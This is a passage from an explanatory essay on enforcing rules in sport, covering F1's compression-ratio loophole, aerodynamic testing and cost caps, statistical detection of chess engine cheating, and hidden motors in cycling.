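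No official has found that Mercedes broke the rules. In November, F1VILÁG's *Véget érhet a Mercedes kettős égésterének története* (2026) relayed Italian reports that the hot checks had found no abnormal values but were rather poor. The inspectors reportedly had no instruments they could use on the hot parts without risking burns, so they let the cylinder head cool before measuring it. They also allowed a tolerance up to 16.7:1. If these unofficial reports are accurate, the hot test was in part another cold test, and passing it was weak evidence of compliance. If the extra chamber exists and its duct closes because of engine speed rather than temperature, heating a stationary engine to exactly 130°C would not reveal it either.

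According to the same reports, the FIA and the manufacturers have agreed to put a sensor in the combustion chamber from 2027 to check compression in real time, though the FIA has not announced this. The sensor would be the obvious solution because officials would measure the engine in the condition the limit was meant to govern, but teams could then look for ways around it.

### Ingenuity or close reading?

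GrandPrix247's *Mercedes' engine compression ratio innovation is the spirit of Formula 1* (2026) argued that designs like this are what the sport is for. That view has some merit, because Formula 1 is a contest between engineers as well as drivers. If the FIA banned every idea it had not foreseen, teams would have little reason to look for any. A loophole can also help an outsider. Brawn's team won the 2009 championship after nearly closing the previous winter, when its owner, Honda, withdrew.

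The opposing argument, that loopholes reward whoever reads the test most closely, applies much better to some designs than to others. Renault's mass damper and dual-axis steering would have made a car faster on any circuit under any system of inspection. Their inventors had found new ways to control a car. But every engine designer already knows how to raise the compression ratio by leaving less space above the piston, and teams were allowed 18:1 until 2025. If Mercedes did what its rivals believed, the difficult part was making the ratio lower whenever an official measured it. Designing a wing that stays stiff only under the test load likewise takes skill at passing the test. Such work can be brilliant, but it loses its value as soon as the FIA improves its test, and until then rivals have to pay to develop the same otherwise useless skill. Teams wasted money in a similar way on disguised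 traction control before 2001.

The case for tolerating loopholes is strong when a design exploits something the rule-makers had not thought of, but weak when it exploits only a difference between test and race conditions. Even then, it would be wrong to punish a team that had disclosed its design and passed the FIA's published test. The FIA is better placed than anyone to find such differences in advance, because it writes the test and manufacturers must submit their engines for approval. It could let the first team to report a gap keep the benefit for a fixed period, as it in effect did with dual-axis steering, and then close it for everyone.

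## Can a limit on computing power or spending be enforced?

Formula 1's limits on development are harder to check than its limits on the car, because a wing looks the same whether its designers tried fifty shapes or five thousand. The FIA gets most of its figures for wind-tunnel runs, computer simulations and spending from the teams.

### Why the FIA rations airflow research

A team can study airflow by blowing air over a scale model in a wind tunnel and measuring the forces on it. It can also use computational fluid dynamics (CFD), in which a computer divides the space around a digital car into millions of cells and calculates how the air moves through them. With either method, a team that can afford more tests can try more shapes and keep the best, so its rivals feel they have to match it. The FIA says it restricts this work to control costs and limit its "escalation". According to GPblog's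 *2026 wind tunnel allocation time* (2025), the restrictions are also meant to narrow the gap between the top teams and the smaller ones.

The FIA pursues that second aim with a sliding scale that gives the least successful teams the most testing. Motorsport Week's *Could the F1 grid be reshaped by the reset of aerodynamic testing* (2025) dates the scale to 2021. The FIA has also restricted when teams may use their allowance. According to RaceFans' *F1 teams banned from working on 2026 car designs* (2023), teams could not start on their 2026 cars until the year before the new rules took effect. Without that restriction, a team could have given up on a season or two and used its whole allowance to get ahead on its 2026 car.

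### Two thousand shapes and six million units

Article F4 of the FIA's operational regulations (June 2026 edition) divides the year into six testing periods. In each period, the baseline limits for wind-tunnel testing are 320 runs and 80 hours of moving air. The baseline limits for computational fluid dynamics (CFD) are 2,000 new geometries and 6 million allocation unit hours.

A geometry is one digital shape of a car or part of a car. A team may lower, tilt or steer the same shape, or move its adjustable wing flaps, without using another geometry. If the team alters the bodywork, the FIA counts the result as a new geometry.

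Last year's champion gets 70% of the baseline. The share rises by five percentage points for each place down the table, to 115% for a new team or one that finished tenth or lower. The last team may do 64% more testing than the champion. After three periods the FIA recalculates the shares from the current standings, so a team that has moved up the table loses some of its allowance mid-season.

Allocation unit hours measure computing. The FIA calculates them for each simulation as follows:

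allocation unit hours = processor cores × solver seconds × clock speed in gigahertz ÷ 3,600

A core is the part of a processor that carries out instructions, and its clock speed in gigahertz (GHz) is how many billions of steps it takes each second. If a team runs the solver, the program that calculates the airflow, on 1,000 cores at 3 GHz for one hour, it uses 1,000 × 3,600 × 3 ÷ 3,600 = 3,000 units. The baseline allows 2,000 such runs in a period, and the champion's share allows 1,400.

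The champion may simulate 1,400 new geometries, so with runs of this size it could test each shape only once. That isn't enough to see how a wing behaves both on a straight and in a corner. To test each shape in several positions, the team has to use less computing per simulation or try fewer shapes. A limit on geometries alone would let rich teams run enormous simulations of each one, and a limit on computing alone would let them test a huge number of shapes crudely.

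Because the formula counts a processor's steps and not the work done in each one, a team can simulate more airflow within the same limit by choosing better processors or writing a better solver. The FIA doesn't try to prevent this, but it requires that any type of computer a team declares be available to the other teams, so no team can use an exclusive chip. It also says it will revise the limits periodically as CFD advances.

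### Ways to cheat the meter

The simplest way to cheat would be to run simulations on a computer the FIA doesn't know about. Teams may run the solver only on computers they have declared, and each declaration gives the manufacturer, model, location and number of cores.

A team could also understate its clock speed or slow its processors down on purpose. CFD programs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so halving the clock speed would halve the usage counted per second but might make the run take much less than twice as long. The FIA blocks both methods by counting every run at no less than the manufacturer's standard speed. If a team uses a faster mode, the FIA counts the whole run at the highest speed the processor could reach.

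A team could also keep its declared processors running while other chips did the arithmetic. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the obvious choice because they perform thousands of calculations at once. For now, all of the solver's arithmetic must run on the declared central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that the formula was written for.

A team could try to get around the limit by having someone else run its simulations, so the FIA counts simulations by a team's affiliates and contractors as the team's own. It also counts those that an outside company runs "for its own purposes" if the company then gives the team the results. Simulations of a half-size car, or of a car in water, count too, because the results would still reveal how air flows around the real car.

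Teams might also test several shapes and count them as one. A car in a simulation must normally be symmetrical, presumably because a team could otherwise test one design on the left and another on the right. Teams also may not change the conditions at the edge of a simulation to imitate a different shape. In the wind tunnel, a run begins when the air speed exceeds 5 metres per second, and nobody may alter the model's shape until the air has almost stopped.

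To check compliance, the FIA requires teams to report after each period and to keep the complete surface mesh, a digital model of the car's surface, from every simulation for at least 24 months. An inspector can compare two meshes to see whether the team changed a shape without counting it. Teams must also photograph the wind-tunnel model at the start of every run, and the FIA arranges independent inspections of both tunnels and computers.

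If a team exceeds a limit, the FIA cuts its later allowance by at least ten times the excess. A team that makes 325 runs when it is allowed 320 may make only 270 in the next period. If a run is worth about the same in either period, a team can expect to lose more than it gains by cheating once the chance of being caught rises above one in ten, even before any further penalty. The deterrent is weaker late in a close season, when an extra run could save a championship and is worth more than one the following winter.

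These checks work best on the computers a team has declared. They would not directly reveal a second cluster rented under another name, because the team supplies the stored meshes. An inspector could instead pick a part on the car and ask to see the simulations that led to it. A part with no simulation history would be suspicious, although a team could make up a plausible history with a few legal runs.

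The FIA monitors engine development more closely than computational fluid dynamics (CFD) work. Manufacturers must record the use of their engine test benches with FIA-approved hardware and software, and photograph each bench every ten minutes. Article F4 has no equivalent requirement for CFD computers. An FIA-approved recorder on each declared cluster would make logs harder to falsify, but it wouldn't detect undeclared clusters.

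The FIA has promised rules that would allow GPUs from 1 January 2028, but in June its list of approved changes for that year was still empty. Lorenzo Giorgetti, Ferrari's chief racing revenue officer, told a conference in Dubai on 7 December 2026 that the rules still prevented teams from using GPUs and that the FIA was reviewing the matter (Dina, 2026, *Ferrari says F1 rules still ban GPUs*). The written ban is narrower than he described, since it covers only the solver.

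The FIA will need a different formula for GPUs. Under the present formula, a GPU with 10,000 small cores at 2 GHz would use 20,000 units an hour, about the same as 6,667 CPU cores at 3 GHz, which almost certainly overstates what the GPU can do. If the FIA sets the new rate too low, every team will have to buy GPUs, and if it sets the rate too high, nobody will use them.

### Can a team predict what it may not simulate?

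A team can train a machine-learning model, called a surrogate, on many shapes from its past simulations and the airflow that CFD calculated for each. The model learns to predict the airflow around new shapes, and it is much faster than CFD because it doesn't solve the equations of the flow. Engineers can check it by running the same new designs through both methods, as IBM Research describes doing with the racing-car maker Dallara for several versions of a diffuser.

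Some Formula 1 teams already use surrogates. Racing Bulls has adopted software from the Swiss company Neural Concept that can evaluate thousands of design variants, according to The Engineer's *VCARB F1 team accelerates car design with AI*. *Racing Bulls harnessing AI to fast-track F1 car development* reports that Laurent Mekies, then the team's principal, said the software let the team explore more designs. Neural Concept says that four Formula 1 teams, including Williams, use its platform. In another article, the company writes that the FIA's caps helped to restrict engineers to a handful of designs at a time, but that they can now evaluate thousands continuously. Neural Concept is advertising its product, but if the claim is even roughly right, a team can now examine far more shapes than its simulation quota alone would allow.

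Whether this is legal depends on how one reads Article F4. The FIA divides a restricted simulation into preparation, the solver and post-processing. Post-processing normally means turning the solver's numbers into pictures and summaries, but the FIA also includes "any form or application of machine learning, deep learning or artificial intelligence" based on simulation results. Both CFD limits, on geometries and on computing, apply only to the solver. On this reading, a team may train a surrogate on any number of computers, including GPUs, and run it on any number of new shapes without using up its quota.

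The FIA could object that a surrogate infers the forces on a car, and that its general definition of restricted testing covers any numerical simulation used to "measure, observe or infer" those forces. The definition of the solver also includes "any extension of the simulation" that involves further numerical computation, and the FIA might argue that a prediction for a new shape is such an extension. The FIA also forbids teams from using simulated boundary conditions "or similar" to work out the effect of combining shapes they have tested separately, unless they count this as another geometry.

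The more permissive reading fits the text better, because the FIA put a clause specifically about machine learning in a stage that it doesn't meter. Under this reading, the clause still has some effect because it makes the work part of a restricted simulation. Teams may not do such work during the compulsory factory shutdowns, and they may not share the data. A supplier with four Formula 1 customers therefore can't pool their simulations to train a better model for all of them. But this is an interpretation of the wording, and the FIA does not appear to have ruled on the question publicly.

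In 2024, an Italian newspaper asked Formula 1's chief executive, Stefano Domenicali, whether the sport should restrict teams' use of AI. He replied that it was not ready to, according to Nextgen-Auto's *F1 not ready to regulate use of AI*. Domenicali runs the commercial side of the sport and doesn't write its rules. His company knew that machine learning could replace some simulations, because its own engineers had explored using it that way. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, wrote that the engineers hoped to find promising designs with fewer CFD runs.

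Even on the permissive reading, the quota still matters. A surrogate learns from simulations that the FIA has counted, and it is likely to be least reliable for shapes unlike any it was trained on, which may be the most interesting ones. A sensible team would confirm its best candidates with CFD and then in the wind tunnel. The FIA is still rationing evidence about new shapes, but a team with a good model can get more out of each piece of evidence. (Limits on the computing used to train AI models have the same weakness.)

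Stored simulation results may weaken the sliding scale more than they weaken the cap itself. A champion that runs all its permitted simulations can add up to 8,400 geometries a year to its archive, which it keeps when its quota shrinks. A new team gets 115% of the baseline but has no past results to learn from. Major rule changes reduce the champion's advantage because old simulations are less relevant to a new kind of car.

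Counting a surrogate model's predictions would be difficult, because they take little computing and can be made without leaving a trace on a declared machine. The FIA could more easily cut the solver allowance as models improve, and it already has the power to do so. But this would be unfair to teams without good models, which may be the teams the scale is meant to help.

The FIA has meanwhile been adding to its own computing power. *AI to help design future F1 cars after AWS becomes FIA partner* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the FIA can now answer aerodynamic questions in hours instead of months, and will use this ability to prepare the 2030 rules. If it also uses the extra computing power to search its draft rules for loopholes, it might find one like the double diffuser before a team does.

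### Red Bull's missing millions

Computing time is a physical quantity, but a team's spending under the cost cap depends on which expenses count. The first serious dispute over the cap was almost entirely about which expenses to include.

For 2021, the first year the cap applied in full, Red Bull reported relevant costs of £114,293,000, about £3.7 million below its cap of £118,036,000. The FIA's auditors found 13 items, worth £5,607,000, that the team had wrongly left out or adjusted. These put the team £1,864,000, or 1.6%, over the cap. The FIA's *RBR Public Summary ABA / Article 6.32* (2022) lists the items, which include catering, bonuses, social security contributions, travel, the use of engines, and a clerical error in charges from the company's engine division. Sports Illustrated (2022) adds sick pay and the value of unused parts.

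Red Bull had also mishandled a tax credit worth £1,431,348. The FIA acknowledged that if the team had treated it correctly, the overspend would have been £432,652, or 0.37%. The larger figure was the formal breach, but the smaller one is a better guide to how much extra development the team could have bought. The mistake is also slight evidence against the idea that Red Bull was hiding its spending, since a team doing so would hardly pass up a credit that lowered its total.

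*Red Bull handed $7m fine, aero testing reduction for cost cap breach* reports that Red Bull "fiercely denied" breaking the cap. The team then negotiated a settlement. The Race's *What is an accepted breach agreement in F1's cost cap rules?* compares such settlements to plea bargains. They are available for paperwork errors and for overspends of less than 5% of the cap, which in 2021 meant up to almost £5.9 million.

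In the agreement of 26 October 2022, Red Bull accepted a $7 million fine and a 10% cut in its aerodynamic testing for a year. The FIA applied the cut to the team's percentage on the sliding scale, so a champion's 70% would become 63%. At the present baseline, that would allow 1,260 new geometries in each period instead of 1,400. The FIA said there was no accusation or evidence that Red Bull had acted in bad faith or concealed anything, and that the rules were complex and new.

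Critics objected to the FIA's handling of the case and called for a harsher sporting penalty instead of a fine, according to Scroll.in. Their argument was reasonable. Max Verstappen had won the 2021 drivers' title for Red Bull, and the agreement came more than ten months after that season ended. Motor Sport Magazine noted that a negotiated penalty could not include a points deduction, so settling protected his title. The fine also didn't reduce what Red Bull could spend on its car, because it didn't count toward that year's cap.

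But the fine was large for the offence. Jackson, in The Independent, put it at £6.07 million, more than three times the formal overspend and 14 times the smaller figure. Taking away a championship over an excess of 0.37%, with no finding of dishonesty, would have been disproportionate.

The loss of testing time was the better penalty, because it took back the kind of advantage that overspending might have bought. Motor Sport Magazine predicted that it would hurt Red Bull severely, since the team already had the smallest testing allowance. Red Bull went on to win 21 of the 22 races in 2023, with the cut in force for most of the season. The penalty may still have hurt the team later, because teams do much of the work on a car the year before it races, and Red Bull lost the constructors' title in 2024. Its rivals had also improved by then, so nobody can say how much the penalty contributed.

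### Whose knowledge is it?

An accountant can establish whom a team paid and for what, but not where an idea came from. Several leading teams have divisions that work on other projects, such as yachts and bicycles, and the wages of the engineers in those divisions can fall outside the cost cap. Rivals suspected that some of these engineers were also helping with the racing car, though Noble (2026), in *FIA imposes draconian rules on teams to stop cost cap exploitation*, stresses that nobody proved it.

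In 2023 the FIA first required teams to account for the full cost of any intellectual property that such a division passed to the racing team. Later it required teams to charge the cap for the full salary, not just part of it, of anyone who contributed anything to the Formula 1 team. Both rules still relied on teams to report the contribution, and a designer could give a colleague a useful suggestion without anyone recording it.

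For 2027, the FIA has adopted twelve pages of new rules that divide each factory into areas for Formula 1 staff and areas for everyone else. The areas must have electronic locks, and the team must keep entry logs for three years. The two groups may use the same wind tunnel or simulator, but not at the same time. They may share a canteen, provided that nobody does their core work there. Their computer systems must be completely separate. The racing team may share some knowledge with the other projects but may not receive any from them.

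Someone who moves to the racing side must first spend three months working for neither side, and then work only on Formula 1 for a year. Someone moving the other way needs a new contract and a new email address, and their salary still counts towards that year's cap. These rules stop teams from moving people back and forth to keep their wages outside the cap while still using their knowledge.

Inspectors can check whose card opened a door and which files an account could reach, but not what an engineer knows. A determined team could still get round the rules, because the logs won't record a conversation between two engineers at home, but it could no longer blame the office layout for the sharing of information. Honest teams will also have to pay for the locks, the separate computers and the idle months. Noble reports that several teams resisted the changes and some will have to reorganise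 their work to comply.

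## How is help from a chess engine detected when no device is found?

A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and recommends moves, and one running on an ordinary phone can beat any human. A player with an accomplice doesn't need to carry the phone. Inspectors in motor racing can take a car apart to look for banned automation, but a move recommended by an engine looks like any other once it is on the board.

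A cheat also needs very little help. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two copies of the engine Stockfish play each other at the level of a club player while a full-strength copy advised White. With one point for a win and half a point for a draw, White averaged 0.51 points a game without advice, 0.71 with one well-timed hint and 0.82 with two. Timing mattered more than the number of hints, since five at random moments gave an average of only 0.585. Keren estimates that a human would average about 0.63 with one well-timed hint, because humans waste more of their advantages than engines do. That is still worth about 85 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players.

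### Phones, scanners and delayed broadcasts

The *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) of FIDE, the world chess federation, make it an offence to bring a phone into the playing hall or to refuse a search or a scan. Officials don't have to prove that the player used the phone, just as the FIA no longer has to prove that a team switched on a forbidden program.

How thoroughly officials search depends on the event. FIDE's *Fair Play Protection Measures* (2024) require world championships to have a separate fair play team, which checks players at random and after their games. An ordinary tournament must use at least one item from a list that includes metal detectors, thermal cameras, Bluetooth scanners and non-linear scanners, which can find electronics that are switched off. FIDE initially made these measures compulsory only for its own world events and those it helps pay for.

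Searching players doesn't stop an accomplice from following the game on the internet, so organisers also delay the broadcast. FIDE's *Fair Play Provisions* for a tournament in Shymkent, Kazakhstan, set the delay at 15 minutes, and by then the player will usually have had to move.

At the 2010 Chess Olympiad, Cyril Marzolo followed the games of Sébastien Feller, a member of the French team, from France. He ran them through an engine and texted moves to the team captain, Arnaud Hauchard, who passed them on by standing beside particular tables. Feller needed no device, so officials could have searched him before every game and found nothing. A delay in broadcasting the games would have disrupted the scheme. An official of the French federation discovered it from messages on Marzolo's phone. FIDE banned all three men in 2012, Feller for two years and nine months, although he had denied cheating.

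In online games, players are usually at home, where nobody can scan the room. Organisers can require a camera, a microphone and a shared screen, and some also put monitoring software on players' computers. These measures don't reveal a phone outside the camera's view. FIDE doesn't treat a lost camera connection as cheating in itself, though officials may penalise it.

Online chess sites therefore rely heavily on data. Chess.com, the largest, closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair play rules, according to Keren. Oxera's *Computer move?* notes that the big sites have not published the details of their detection systems. Secrecy makes the systems harder to evade, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how many of the closed accounts belonged to honest players.

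### How often should a player agree with the engine?

If officials find no phone or messages, they can still analyze the player's moves. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has developed a method that uses only the moves. In *Littlewood's Law* (2013), he described it as a test of whether a player's moves correlate "too closely" with those of strong programs.

Agreement with the engine is not suspicious in itself, because many positions have an obvious best move. In *Arbiters Corner April 2025*, Regan (2025) expects a player rated 2100, a strong club player, to choose the engine's top move about 50% of the time. The figure is 39% for a player rated 1400 and only 61% for one rated 2800, roughly the level of the world's best.

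Suppose that a player's rating implies 55% agreement, and that over 250 moves the player agrees with the engine 65% of the time. Luck alone will produce some gap. If each move were like the toss of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, the standard deviation (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) would be

√(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 250) = 0.0315, or 3.15 percentage points.

The player is 10 points above expectation. Dividing this gap by the standard deviation, 3.15, gives a z-score of about 3.2. About 7 in 10,000 honest players would score this high or higher.

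The 55% is the weak point in this calculation because it is an average over all kinds of positions, and this player may have faced unusually easy ones. If the correct figure for these positions is 60%, the z-score falls to 1.6, which is unremarkable.

Regan uses a rough test of this kind only for screening. It covers moves 9 to 60, which leaves out the opening moves that players often know by heart, and can rate everyone in a tournament within an hour. His full test takes hours of computing per game because it estimates the probability of every legal move in every position. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, a set of his slides, gives the basic formula:

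pᵢ = p₁ × exp(−(δᵢ ÷ s)ᶜ)

Here p₁ is the probability that the player chooses the best move, pᵢ is the probability of some other move, and δᵢ is how much worse the engine rates that move. The other two numbers describe the player. A low s (sensitivity) means the player notices small differences between moves, and a high c (consistency) means the player avoids large mistakes.

Suppose a hypothetical player with s = 0.1 and c = 0.5 has three reasonable moves, the second 0.1 pawns worse than the best and the third 0.4 pawns worse. The formula makes their probabilities proportional to 1, 0.37 and 0.14, so the player should find the best move about 67% of the time. If the alternatives are instead 0.9 and 1.6 pawns worse, the figure rises to 94%, so matching the engine in that position is hardly evidence of cheating.

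The full test adds up these probabilities to get the expected number of matches, then calculates a z-score as before. It also measures how often the player chose a move as good as the engine's favourite, and how much the player's mistakes worsened their position. Regan combines the three results into one score. He runs millions of randomised trials to check that honest players' scores follow the bell curve, according to *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*. He says that when the full test changes a suspicious screening result, it most often lowers it, because the positions were more clear-cut than usual.

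### Seven honest players in ten thousand

Even a perfect model would flag about 7 of every 10,000 honest players at a tail probability of 0.0007. Whether a flagged player is likely to have cheated depends on how common cheating is.

Regan estimates that between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 players cheat in over-the-board chess, where the opponents sit at the same table. At the lower rate, a group of 10,000 players contains one cheat. Flagging everyone with a z-score of at least 3.2 would pick out seven honest players and at most one cheat, so a flagged player is probably innocent. Regan puts the online rate at nearly 2%. In a group of 10,000 online players, the same test would flag seven honest players and up to 200 cheats, so up to about 97% of those flagged would be guilty.

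The number of tests also matters. Players produce nearly 100,000 results a year in FIDE events with prizes, so a threshold of 3.2 would flag about 70 honest performances annually. An arbiter who sees only one of them may take it as strong evidence of cheating.

FIDE has set its thresholds far higher for these reasons. If there is no other evidence, it requires a z-score of 5.00 over the board and 4.25 online. An honest player would reach the first about once in 3.5 million attempts and the second about once in 100,000. A score of 2.50 is enough to support other evidence, such as a phone.

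If one player in 5,000 cheats and every cheat scores at least 5.00, the odds are about 700 to 1 that a player with such a score cheated. If only one cheat in ten scored that high, because the rest used the engine more sparingly, the odds would fall to about 70 to 1. The threshold is strict in either case, but the precise odds depend on how cheats behave, which nobody knows well.

FIDE normally has to prove cheating to the standard of "comfortable satisfaction", a term from sports law. A FIDE rule places this standard above the balance of probability and below proof beyond reasonable doubt. But if a player's score exceeds the threshold and FIDE brings charges, it presumes cheating and the player has to show otherwise. An innocent player might be able to show that the moves came from preparation at home, but it is hard to think of many other ways to rebut a probability.

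The amateurs Ivan Tetimov and Arcangelo Ricciardi each received a two-year ban. FIDE's ethics commission said that the statistics had been decisive in both cases. Without them, it might not have been certain enough to convict. In Tetimov's case, the commission also accepted that circumstantial evidence can add up to proof.

### One hint a game

Regan's method works best against players who follow the engine for much of a game. If the player from the earlier example, with 55% expected agreement, takes only one hint a game, always in a position where the chance of finding the best move unaided was 30%, each hint adds 0.7 of a match on average. Over ten games of 25 analysed moves each, that makes seven extra matches, and the standard deviation is nearly eight. The expected z-score is therefore about 0.9, well within the normal range. The player would need to cheat in more than 300 games before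 the expected score reached 5.00.

Analysing more games strengthens the evidence only if the player cheated in them. Including honest games weakens it, but picking out the suspicious games afterwards makes an innocent player look guilty.

Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, propose looking at when good moves occur. Honest players tend to play worse as positions get harder, whereas someone who consults an engine at difficult moments may suddenly play better. Regan's formula can miss this pattern because it adds all positions together. In a simulation, Turk and Polson rearranged the moves of honest games so that the best ones came at the hardest moments. The z-score did not change, but their test caught 61% of these simulated cheats within 40 games.

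This is a promising result, but the simulation favors the test, because Turk and Polson programmed the cheating to follow the pattern the test is designed to detect. A real cheat whose average stayed the same would also have to play worse than usual in the easier positions. Over a 40-game match, the test caught 79% of simulated players who took help on 12 of 40 moves a game. But even this test had almost no chance of catching those who took help on five or fewer moves a game, and Keren's players needed help on only one or two.

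### Confessions and suspicions

The strongest cases have come from evidence other than the moves. In July 2019, officials at a tournament in Strasbourg caught the grandmaster Igors Rausis using a phone in a toilet, and he confessed. He had climbed close to a rating of 2700 in his late fifties, when most players are declining. Yuri Garrett of FIDE's fair play commission wrote at the time that the commission had been following a player for a long while because of Regan's statistics. The commission used the statistics to decide whom to watch, and the phone and confession supplied the proof. FIDE banned Rausis for six years and took away his grandmaster title.

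At the Spanish Team Championship in October 2024, officials learned of a phone in a toilet with a note asking people not to touch it. The chief arbiter had the toilet locked to see who would come back. Kirill Shevchenko, a grandmaster ranked among the world's top 100, tried the locked door and then ignored an open toilet, according to FIDE's *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship* (2025). Both of his opponents so far had complained that he kept leaving the board. He admitted hiding the phone and using it during a game to open Lichess, a chess site with a built-in engine, but denied that this had affected his play.

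Regan's test would not have been enough to convict Shevchenko. One version of the analysis gave a score above 2.50, but the versions using newer engines gave scores below that. The panel gave the threshold for a conviction on statistics alone as 4.5, although it is 5.00 in the regulations. In March 2025 the panel found that Shevchenko had attempted to cheat, but was not comfortably satisfied that he had succeeded. It banned him for three years, with one year suspended, and let him keep his title.

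In August, FIDE's appeal chamber ruled that the confession was sufficient evidence of cheating and that an attempt was just as serious under the rules. It kept the ban and revoked the title. The low scores show that an admitted attempt can leave little trace in the moves. They don't necessarily mean that the statistics failed to detect engine-assisted moves, since nobody established whether Shevchenko had followed an engine's advice.

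In September 2022, Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day and later publicly accused Niemann of cheating more often, and more recently, than he had admitted. No device had been found, and Niemann, who had admitted cheating online at 12 and 16, said he had never cheated over the board.

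ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?* (2022) reported that Regan had analysed two years of Niemann's games, online and offline. According to Time, Regan found Niemann's recent play within the expected range for his rating but did not claim that this exonerated him. In October 2022, Chess.com published a 72-page report concluding that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games. Chess.com had no direct evidence that he had cheated against Carlsen or in any other over-the-board game. Regan largely endorsed the report, so he objected when Niemann's lawyers used his findings to suggest otherwise.

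Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for at least $100 million. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2023, and the parties settled that August. Chess.com let Niemann back onto its site but stood by its report, and Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence of cheating in St. Louis. FIDE later fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason, but cleared him of making a reckless accusation.

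Niemann has admitted to some online cheating, and Chess.com alleges more, but the suspicion that he also cheated over the board is unsupported. A normal z-score can't rule out one or two hints in a single game, but that is true of every player, so it would be unfair to hold it against Niemann in particular.

Vladimir Kramnik, another former world champion, has done much harm with home-made statistics. In November 2023, he suggested that Hikaru Nakamura's score of 45.5 out of 46 in online games was too improbable to have been achieved honestly. But a strong player who plays thousands of games against weaker opponents will sometimes have such a streak, so one picked out afterwards is weak evidence of cheating. Turk and Polson write that Chess.com had produced nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating.

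Kramnik made similar insinuations about other players, including David Navara and Daniel Naroditsky. Brown (2026), in *Chess federation suspends former world champion*, reports that Naroditsky, who died in October 2025, had denied cheating and said people assumed the worst whenever he started doing well. In July 2026, FIDE banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, for offences that included unjustified public accusations and cyberbullying. It did not rule on whether his method worked, because he had not fully disclosed it. Kramnik said he would appeal.

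FIDE's rules against such accusations also protect its procedure for handling suspected cheating. A player may still privately report a suspicion to an arbiter, but FIDE rejects complaints based only on the assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating.

### Letting players use engines

Correspondence chess has no such disputes at its highest level because the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows players to use engines. Players once sent their moves by post and now enter them on a server, and they have days to think about each one. A ban would be almost impossible to enforce, since nobody can watch a player at home for the year or more that a game may last. The FIA gave a similar reason for legalising traction control in 2001.

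Players still choose which openings to aim for, decide which lines the engine should examine more deeply, and look for positions that it misjudges. But these choices have mattered less as engines have improved. Hans Berliner won 12 of his 16 games in the world championship final that ended in 1968. In the finals of the early 2020s, roughly nine in ten games or more were draws, and a player could become champion with only a few wins.

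Legalizing engines has removed the suspicion of cheating and the disadvantage to honest players. It has also removed most mistakes, and games are very hard to win without them. The ICCF now also runs events in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that players can't rely on known openings. This makes the games more varied, but both players can still use engines to choose their moves.

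## What does searching competitors' equipment achieve?

A cyclist who wants help from a motor has to bring it to the race, whereas a chess player can cheat without carrying any device. Cycling's world governing body, the Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), has made tens of thousands of checks for hidden motors since 2016 and has found one at elite level. Publishers of competitive computer games search players' computers for cheating programs and ban thousands of accounts. Both numbers depend on how people search as well as on how many cheat, so they are not enough to conclude that cycling is clean or that games are full of cheats.

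### Finding a motor

A hidden motor doesn't need to be powerful. Cyclingnews' *A €600K X-ray, an ex-Homeland Security investigator, and a murky underworld* puts the likely output of a modern one at 20 to 50 watts, enough for a race-winning attack that wouldn't immediately look suspicious.

The quickest check is a magnetic scan. An official passes a tablet along the bike's frame. An adapter on the tablet creates a magnetic field, and software measures how the bike disturbs it. A motor contains magnets and metal coils, so it should disturb the field noticeably. One official can scan a whole team's bikes outside its bus before the start.

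X-rays show what is inside a bike's frame, but the UCI long considered them too slow for routine use. They also required a lot of space to keep the public safe, and the law on them varied from country to country. The first machine cost about half a million euros. In 2021 the UCI presented a portable one that weighs 3.5 kg and costs €45,000 (Boulenger, 2021, *L'UCI présente sa nouvelle arme contre le dopage technologique*). If an image looks wrong, officials can put a camera inside the frame or take the bike apart. Dismantling is conclusive for that bike, but officials could not dismantle every competitor's bike each morning.

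Officials found a hidden motor the first time they used the magnetic scanner. On 30 January 2016, at the Cyclo-cross World Championships in Zolder, Belgium, they scanned a spare bike in the pit area of Femke Van den Driessche, a 19-year-old Belgian. According to TNT Sports, the seat tube contained a motor and battery, controlled by a Bluetooth switch under the handlebar tape. Van den Driessche said that the bike belonged to a friend. But the UCI's rules prohibit the mere presence of a motorised bike at a race, so officials did not have to show that she had ridden it. The UCI (2016) suspended her for six years, backdated to October 2015, cancelled her results from that date, and fined her 20,000 Swiss francs.

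Her motor was a Vivax, which anyone could buy. The case proved that the scanner could find that kind of motor, but not that it could find one designed to evade it.

### Doubts about the tablets

A few months later, the French television programme *Stade 2* and the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* claimed that the UCI was missing motors. Their reporters had used thermal cameras at two Italian races and said they had seen seven riders using motors, five in the seat tube and two in the rear hub. The UCI replied that magnetic scanning was "by far the most cost effective, reliable and accurate method", according to Cycling Weekly's *UCI*. Nobody confirmed any of the seven cases. A warm patch on a bike can come from friction in a bearing, so the footage justified inspecting those bikes but did not prove they had motors.

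*Stade 2* criticised the UCI's scanning tablets again in September 2017. The UCI (2017) answered that the people using the scanner in the programme had received no training. It also cited Microbac, an American testing laboratory, which had found that trained staff detected the hidden motor in every scan. That is a good result for the equipment Microbac tested, but it doesn't show how well the scanner would detect an unfamiliar design, or how well it would work when an official has dozens of bikes to check before the start.

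False alarms may be a bigger problem. Batteries for electronic gear-shifting can look like part of a motor. In 2023 the podcast RadioCycling reported that some bikes were giving high magnetic readings for unknown reasons, possibly their materials. Officials are supposed to dismantle such bikes, but RadioCycling understood that they had not, according to road.cc. If so, a bike with a real motor could have given a high reading without anyone looking further.

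By 2024 the UCI's president, David Lappartient, had also criticized the tablets, saying, "It's better than nothing, but it's not consistent enough", according to road.cc. A year earlier, the UCI had told riders that it was impossible to get away with a hidden motor.

### Fewer scans, and gaps between them

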